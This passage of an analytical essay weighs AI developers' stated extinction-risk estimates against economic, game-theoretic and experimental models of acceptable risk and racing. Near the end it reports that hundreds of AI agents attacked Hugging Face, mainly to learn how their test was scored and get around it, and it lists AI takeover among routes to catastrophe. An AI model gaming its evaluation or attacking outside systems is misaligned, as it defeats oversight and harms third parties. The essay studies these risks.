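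Greater risk aversion (a higher γ) makes society much more cautious, even at a yearly risk of 1 percent. With γ at 2, society runs the AI for four and a half years, gains 57 percent in consumption and accepts a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, it stops after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

Jones then sets a simpler choice, closer to the question people ask about p(doom). Society either adopts AI, with a single chance of immediate extinction, or never does. He adds up the utility of everyone over time, U, with later years counting for less, and finds the risk at which the two options are equally good:

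cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI, if it goes well).

The table gives his cutoffs. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The third column describes an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
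| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a later talk by Jones (2025), gave the cutoff for growth alone as "2% or less" at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but his table shows a cutoff that low only at 3. Risk aversion between 1 and 2 matters most for the odds that AI leaders have stated. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5, which gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for growth alone in Jones's formula. On that estimate, Amodei's lowest figure is close to the cutoff, and his highest is far too high for growth alone to justify.

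### Why longer life changes the answer

The effect of longer life is easiest to see at a risk aversion of 2, where Jones's utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life today is worth 6 units, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7, because extra consumption soon adds very little. With later years discounted, life without AI is worth 325 units in total. Growth of 10 percent raises the total to about 342, and infinite consumption raises it only to 350. A gain of 17 or 25 units does not justify a large risk of losing 325.

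Halving the death rate as well raises the total to 458. People who live longer get the full value of each extra year, including the 6 units that come from being alive at today's standard of living, whereas more consumption can only add to the small part above 6. Jones also says that reduced mortality is in the same units as extinction risk, because a person who dies of cancer and a person killed by AI both lose the rest of their lives. Society can therefore trade one risk of death against the other, and even quite cautious people would accept a one-in-four chance of extinction.

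In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones assumes this gain to see what would follow. He thinks an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would surely also produce medical advances, but he does not estimate their size. A developer who relies on this argument needs to expect the human lifespan to come close to doubling, but only if someone builds the AI.

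### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced many readers to the risk from superintelligence, bases his whole argument on the prospect of longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

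He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year. That would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

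(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

This is the strongest argument for accepting a high risk on behalf of people now alive, but the 97 percent depends heavily on the centuries of extra life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year in some of his later models. Applying that rate to this first choice lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent, and to 15 percent if the gain is only 20 years. Amodei's 10 percent is below all of these limits, but his 25 percent is above the 15 percent limit.

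However, a risk that is better than never building AI may still be worse than waiting. A patient with a year to live might put off an operation for a month if a better surgeon were about to arrive. Bostrom models this too. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Before any discounting, the best time to wait is

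t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the result is negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 25 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is just under three years, and the launch then carries a risk of about 19 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, the best choice is to launch at once. A year's wait would reduce the risk from AI by only one percentage point, and 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime.

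That death rate is too high for short delays. At 2.5 percent, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8 percent. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the best delay is about 13 years for a starting risk of 25 percent and about four years for 10 percent. In both cases the risk at launch is about 6 percent. The true best delay is somewhere between the results for the two death rates, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they grow older. Even so, a developer who puts the risk at 25 percent and expects steady progress on safety gets much less support from this model than the 97 percent figure implies.

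In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before full release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, noted that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, since a pause only works if someone times it correctly. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

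### Who has agreed to the operation

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that Bostrom leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's wishes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent his main demand. He accepts that waiting for everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. This is closer to a referendum than to a patient's consent, since it could still impose the risk on billions of people who voted against it. Developers do not have the consent of such a majority either.

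A defender of building could reply that a ban also decides for people who have not agreed to it, including someone with a terminal illness who might gladly take the gamble. The reply has some force, but her illness would kill her without anyone's help, while a developer creates a new danger for people who were not facing it. Bostrom's own analysis makes the problem harder, because he finds that people have reason to want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable do better to wait. A single launch would impose one date on all of them, and a company does not have the right to choose that date just because the expected benefits are favourable on average.

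It is also unclear whether the public would accept such a trade. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. Jones's model suggests that some people might be more willing to take the risk. He told SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, in an interview for *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that poorer countries might tolerate more risk because extra money matters more there.

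### People who do not exist yet

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. His earlier work is known for emphasizing the vast number of people who could live in the future. In the discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and wants to know what follows from it.

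If future people are given no weight, a launch that is certain to kill a quarter of humanity is no worse than one with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, because each person faces the same risk. But in the first case six billion people survive and can have descendants, while the second could end humanity. Jones also treats the two as equal, but acknowledges that many people would not, which could lower his cutoffs.

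Jones includes future generations, and their effect on the acceptable risk depends on what AI would give them. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls to zero as society stops discounting the future, because a limited gain can't make up for the loss of endless generations. If it also halves the death rate, future generations also live longer, and with very little discounting the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. Jones checked whether this was only because lower mortality makes the population grow faster. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

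These results assume that a society that rejects AI never finds another way to lengthen life. If it could instead get the same medicine a century later, from slower research or a safer AI, the delay would harm people who died in the meantime but not later generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever living. Concern for future people is therefore a much stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to give it up for good. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would give people alive today a good reason to wait longer, though he says that progress has been slow so far.

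### Who receives the gains

Jones assumes that everyone gets the same growth in consumption, and Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the same chance of a long life. The people who build AI would probably gain more than others. Bostrom mentions that those who take part in a successful launch might receive "disproportionate profits and glory", but his paper doesn't examine this. One commenter on the paper feared an outcome in which powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that everyone who survives a launch has a life worth living.

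When the benefits of AI are shared unequally, people who agree on the risk can still disagree about whether to build it. Suppose an ordinary person would lose nine times as much from a catastrophe as they would gain from success. By the B/(B + L) rule from the previous section, that person would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. A founder who would lose the same amount in a catastrophe but gain three times as much from success would accept up to 25 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, the founder therefore has reason to build AI even though the public has reason to stop him.

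Money alone may not explain much of the difference. On Jones's assumptions, extra consumption is worth very little to a billionaire, who should therefore be more careful with his life than a poor person. Fame, power and a place in history may not lose their appeal in the same way, and Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than profit does. Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may simply tolerate more risk than the average person. If founders' risk aversion is about 1 and the public's is 2, founders would accept a 35 percent risk for fast growth on behalf of a public that would accept no more than 5 percent.

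### Which values fit the stated numbers

A reasonable person could choose to build AI at these odds. In Jones's model, a 10 percent risk is acceptable to someone who values wealth almost logarithmically, and to a far more cautious person who expects AI to double the human lifespan. At 25 percent, someone with a risk aversion of 3 would still accept the gamble for a doubled lifespan, though only just. Such a person must also believe that waiting would not make AI much safer, or that too many people would die because of the delay. None of these views is bizarre, so a developer could hold them, believe the risk he states and keep building. The people he puts at risk could still object that he had no right to decide for them.

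There is less evidence that developers reason this way. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's argument and the criticism of it for his readers in February 2026, but did not say whether he agreed. According to Häggström, Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. The argument depends on benefits of that kind, but hoping for them does not specify how much risk of extinction they would justify. Altman in effect rejects the argument by holding that companies must take none of the risk. If he accepted Jones's or Bostrom's reasoning, he could have told the public that some risk was acceptable given what AI would bring them.

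## Why a developer that fears catastrophe may still race

A developer can keep building without sharing Jones's or Bostrom's hopes about the benefits. It may go fast because it expects its rivals to, even if it wishes everyone would slow down. Coxon attributed a version of this reasoning to people at Anthropic. Race dynamics are the incentives that make each developer go faster because its rivals may get ahead. A game small enough to check by hand shows how these incentives work.

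### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each value survival at 100 and compete for a prize of 20, such as market leadership. If they go at the same speed, they split the prize. Otherwise, the faster one takes it all. If both go slowly, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and each developer that races lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. Nobody gets anything in a catastrophe, so a developer's expected payoff is the chance of survival times the sum of 100 and its share of the prize. The table gives one developer's expected payoffs.

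| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer goes slowly | 0.90 × 110 = 99 | 0.85 × 100 = 85 |
| Developer races | 0.85 × 120 = 102 | 0.80 × 110 = 88 |

Each developer gets 3 more by racing than by going slowly, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, accept a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and end up with 88 each instead of the 99 each would get if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers may sincerely believe the risk is 20 percent, and both value survival five times as much as the prize.

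Racing is worthwhile only if it adds little enough danger. If each racer adds d to the risk of catastrophe, racing against a slow rival is worth (0.9 − d) × 120, which exceeds the 99 from going slowly as long as d is below 7.5 percentage points. Against a racing rival, racing is worth (0.9 − 2d) × 110 and going slowly is worth (0.9 − d) × 100, so the limit is again 7.5 points. Racing in this game therefore shows that a developer thinks it adds less than 7.5 points of risk, but not how large it thinks the total risk is. If the risk with both going slowly were 50 percent instead of 10, the limit would fall only to about 4.2 points. Two developers that each added 4 points would still race, at a total risk of 58 percent.

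The limit also depends on the stakes. If survival were worth 1,000 to each developer and the prize still 20, racing would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.9 percentage points to the risk. Someone who races despite thinking extinction is incomparably worse than losing a market must therefore believe either that their own company's speed adds almost nothing to the risk or that its presence reduces it. The head of a leading developer will find the first belief hard to defend.

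The first developer to race gains 3, but its rival loses 14, of which 9 is the rival's expected half of the prize and 5 comes from its added chance of dying. A developer that looks only at its own payoff ignores both losses. The second loss is a hazard externality, the part of the risk a developer adds that falls on others. In the game only the rival bears this risk, but in reality everyone does, and most people have no share in the prize.

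Both developers would be better off under an enforceable rule that made them go slowly, since each would get 99 instead of 88. A developer that races only because it fears a rival should welcome such a rule, even if it won't slow down alone. Opposing the rule would be harder to reconcile with a stated fear of catastrophe than racing is.

The game also assumes that nothing a developer does affects its rival's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the developer races, but might slow down if the developer does. Slowing down then yields 99 if the rival follows and 85 if it doesn't, while racing yields 88. With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if the chance that the rival follows is above 3/14, or about 21 percent, so a developer can defend racing only if it is fairly sure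 that its rival wouldn't follow.

### How much safety a team gives up to win

Real developers also choose how careful to be, and cutting precautions can save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

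A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

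In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then bears the extra risk of disaster. Gain and cost are equal when

s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own safety alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

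With μ at 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take every precaution, so there is no risk. Five teams face a 60 percent risk of disaster, which falls to 20 percent if they halve their enmity. All the teams know these risks when they choose how much precaution to take. A member of one of the five teams with an enmity of 1 could sincerely announce a 60 percent chance of disaster and still see no advantage in taking another precaution.

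Knowing more about the competition usually increases the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each knows its own, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to make up the difference by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its own safety far enough that the runner-up gives up trying to overtake it. It cuts its safety level, s, to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity, so a team with a tiny lead gives up nearly all its precautions.

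Enmity here means minding a rival's success even when the rival's AI is safe, so people who call extinction far worse than losing the race are claiming to have low enmity. With enmity at 0.1 and μ at 2, five teams that knew nothing about capabilities would take every precaution. But if the teams were almost evenly matched, with μ at 0.1, the same enmity would lead to an 80 percent risk, because a small cut in safety would decide the race. Close competition can therefore make a race dangerous even when the teams are only mildly hostile. Governments may also be hostile to their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

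### Separating the prize from the shared risk

In the two-developer game, each developer gains by racing because the faster one wins the whole prize and because each ignores the danger to the other. Gan (2026) measures these two incentives separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model with three developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A smaller share delays the end of the period but gives safety research more time.

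A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the business of all three. If none occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that finishes a year before both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with about 33 percent if all three finish together.

In Gan's main scenario, the three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the same research share, set at the level best for the three jointly, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6 percent.

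Gan explains the difference by calculating how much danger an extra month of delay must remove for a developer to accept it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under the common rule, the only loss from a month's delay is that profits arrive later. Gan sets this loss at 0.25 percent a month, so a delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.25 percentage points of hazard. A developer acting alone bears only a third of the loss that its speed causes, because the rest falls on its two rivals. This hazard externality triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, because a developer that delays loses ground to the others. In total, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes about 8.3 percentage points of hazard,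 33 times the figure under the common rule.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both. The 37 months follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
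| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither force alone comes close to producing the full race. Their effects multiply, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage finds any private gain from speed three times as attractive. The contest's share of the added risk therefore depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent.

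These inputs are judgments made for a scenario, not estimates of what any real company faces. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumes. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is its result.

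Gan's method also shows that a developer's speed is weak evidence of what it believes. Gan assumes a level of danger and calculates how strong the contest must be to explain the racing. A critic could instead assume that the contest is weak and conclude that the developers don't believe in the danger. The model allows both inferences. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, Gan finds that developers would devote more than half of their computing power to research even if speed won them no prize. A developer that expects a 75 percent risk and badly wants the prize could therefore move as fast as one that expects a 10 percent risk and doesn't care about the prize.

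The model weakens the excuse that restraint by one developer is useless. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves, but 18 points is a lot for one company. The reduction depends on Gan's assumption that each developer creates a third of the danger, and it would be smaller for a company well behind the leaders. The model also leaves out all losses outside the three companies, so even a developer that took full account of its rivals' losses would be ignoring most of the harm.

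In the main version of Gan's model, more competitors make catastrophe more likely, as they usually do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The probability is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four or five. Developers respond to more safety work by speeding up, which offsets some of the benefit. If each devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall to about 54 percent, but the same effort under a common rule would bring it to about 4 percent. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so it would leave the incentive to race in place. Publishing every research finding immediately would remove that incentive because nobody could get ahead, but Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete.

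### Whether a high enough risk stops the race

Developers in both of these models choose once and can't react to what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is less than a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

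Whether the firms race depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate, compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of keeping to the safe pace. If the danger is below it, racing forever is an equilibrium and keeping to the safe pace forever is not. If the danger is above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

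With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with the danger at 0.9, where both firms would be better off if they both held back. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races. A difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to keep a firm racing when it expects no cooperation.

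The firms in the model care only about profit, not about deaths, yet a high enough risk still stops them from racing forever. This lends some support to the revealed-belief argument, because race dynamics can't explain racing at every level of risk. If developers kept racing indefinitely, an observer who knew the profit rates and the speed of safety research could calculate the highest risk they could expect, but nobody has measured these quantities for real companies. It is also rational for the firms in the model to race until they catch up with safety knowledge, because there is no danger before then. Hubinger, who called the risk from present models low, could think that developers are still in that phase and should slow down later.

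Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite result. In his model, the first player to deploy human-level AI takes almost everything, the second gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. A player choosing between going first and letting the rival go first expects the same loss from catastrophe either way, so making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. A worse catastrophe even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

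The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how a rival responds when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will deploy anyway, so waiting protects no one. In the two-developer game, this means that a racer adds no risk, so a developer does better by racing however high the total risk is. Fudenberg and Koh allow the rival to respond to a pause by pausing too. Whether a shared danger restrains real developers thus depends largely on whether they would respond to one another like this, and a developer that has never tried slowing down has little evidence that its rivals wouldn't. Tan's remedies instead change the payoffs, by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or by having the winner share the prize.

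Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest models until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals usually increases the danger, because teams choose only once and can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can react may use it to match a rival's sprint, and the expectation of being matched discourages firms from sprinting. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and can change course between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's account is more realistic.

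### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

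A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A winning or tied player who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main expectations in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Among the 338 participants in the main regression, the average player in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but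 those attitudes did not predict it.

The rules may partly explain why the 60 and 90 percent groups had such similar results. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a single unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback by about 7 points in the 60 percent group and 10 in the 90 percent group. Against a rival who always played safe, that one choice was enough to win the whole prize, so a calculating player in either group had good reason to take a little risk.

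Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their registered predictions had failed. In the preregistered model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is even weaker for the claim behind the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only after both sides had played safe, and this result was significant in one of two regressions.

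An unsafe player in the experiment also risked only their own earnings, not their rival's. The same is true in *To regulate or not* (2019), the race model on which the experiment builds. People might take more care if one reckless move could ruin both players, or less if they expected the other player to ruin them anyway. How people play for a £2 prize is also a poor guide to how they would treat the survival of humanity. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that unsafe conduct reveals a taste for risk, since the players who liked risky gambles raced no more recklessly than the rest.

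## Whether taking part in the race lowers the risk

A developer that races only because its rivals are racing accepts that it adds to the danger. Anthropic's leaders make a more ambitious claim, that the world is safer with their company in the race than without it. If they are right, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent can have a good reason to build frontier AI.

The claim is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if an actor takes part and what would have happened without it:

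impact = risk if the developer takes part − risk if it stays out.

A negative result means that the developer makes the world safer. To expect one, it has to believe something close to these five premises:

1. If it stayed out, its rivals would build the same systems at nearly the same pace.
2. It is more careful than they are.
3. Its safety methods spread to them.
4. Important safety research needs frontier systems, which only a participant can count on having.
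5. Its entry does not speed the others up enough to cancel these gains.

### Why the total risk drops out

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent if the developer stays out of the race. Its safety work, including whatever its rivals copy, would remove 3 percentage points. Its entry would also make the competition fiercer, which would add between 1 and 5 points.

| Risk added by competition | Total risk if the developer takes part | Impact |
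|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23% | −2 points |
| 3 points | 25% | none |
| 5 points | 27% | +2 points |

The developer lowers the risk if competition adds less than 3 points and raises it if competition adds more. The threshold would still be 3 points if the risk without the developer were 60 percent instead of 25 percent. An observer who sees such a developer building AI can infer only that it expects to remove more risk than it adds, so the revealed-belief argument cannot establish how high it thinks the total risk is.

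The answer depends on what the founders would do instead. If they could remove 1 point of risk by doing safety research at a university, without adding competition, joining the race would have to remove more than 1 point overall to be the better choice, and the break-even would fall from 3 points to 2.

The total risk also matters when it is close to 100 percent. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, a careful developer removes almost none of the risk by joining the race and can change little except how soon the disaster comes. They compare AI with bridges, which engineers design for a tiny chance of failure, and that standard also applies to the total risk. A defender of Anthropic can reply that the company cannot choose the total. An engineer who expected a dangerous bridge to open with or without her could say that she was there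 to strengthen it, though most people would also expect her to press the authorities to close it.

### Anthropic's case for itself

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company set out its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which said that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human ability, so that researchers would need such systems to make progress. It also said that Anthropic did not want to speed up the field. The company had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research at first, releasing it after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By September 2026 the emphasis had moved to being in front. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, titled an article "You can't do safety from second place", a claim that Shapira took up in *AI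 Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*

Amodei's 2026 essays support different premises. In January's *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defends the first. He calls stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, because the recipe for powerful systems is simple and authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped. He wants democracies to keep a lead that they can use to build AI more carefully, and he thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively.

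Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is mostly about laws. It proposes compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, because a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He says that Anthropic's peers have "come around to the same positions" it had advocated for years. That supports the third premise, although what spread was policy positions rather than safety methods. But he also says that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in recent months, which could have changed his rivals' minds without Anthropic's influence.

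### What rivals would do

The first premise is fairly safe to assume for a single American company. OpenAI and Google were building large models before Anthropic existed and have no obvious reason to stop if Anthropic closes. The premise is weaker when applied to a whole country, as Amodei applies it when he defends it in his January essay.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, begins with the payoffs they think advocates of a national race assume. Each of two nations gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another. Only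 the order of these numbers matters. A nation now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Their argument therefore holds only if the rival is not certain to race, and they decline to say what a nation should do if it is. In 2025 they wrote that an AI race between nations had not begun, since governments were investing relatively little, talent still moved between countries and many of the best models were free to download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, concludes that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the claim that someone worse will build it anyway is less certain than the January essay suggests. However, they are arguing against the view that racing serves a nation's own interests. A company could accept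 all of this and still argue that its taking part makes a race between American companies safer.

### Whether a more careful developer is careful enough

There is little public evidence that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He was at Anthropic only briefly, but he is one of the few people who have seen both companies from the inside. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from both companies, and according to Hubinger, Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

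The argument only requires Anthropic to be safer than its competitors, but that advantage could reduce the risk very little. Suppose the methods that control today's models fail on systems far more capable than people. A developer with a three-month lead could spend all of it on safety, but by then AI systems might be doing most of the research, and capabilities could advance further in those months than in the years before. The careful developer's system would be almost as dangerous as a careless one's, and the 3 points in the example would shrink towards zero.

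Defenders of taking part can answer that even a small reduction in risk is worth having. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a developer that raises the risk by one point causes 80 million deaths in expectation, even if it believes it is helping.

Safety work may also reach fewer dangers than competition does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe:

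- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country attacks a rival before the rival can finish its system.
- A series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
- People hand over power to AI little by little, because competition rewards those who do.

Solving alignment would remove the first danger. It might help with the others, but reducing those also depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to change. A faster race makes all five dangers worse. A developer estimating how much risk its safety research removes is mostly counting reductions in the first danger. It should compare those reductions with the risk it adds across all five.

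### Whether safety research needs the strongest systems

Researchers want frontier models because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and because strong models can do some of the safety research themselves. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* illustrates the first reason with spaceflight, where engineers can study safety from the ground but cannot fully test a spacecraft without launching it.

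However, researchers don't have to build a model to study it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored and get around it. This was important safety research on some of the world's strongest systems, done by people who had not trained them. But they needed an invitation, which a developer doesn't need to study its own models, so the fourth premise is partly an argument for laws giving outsiders access.

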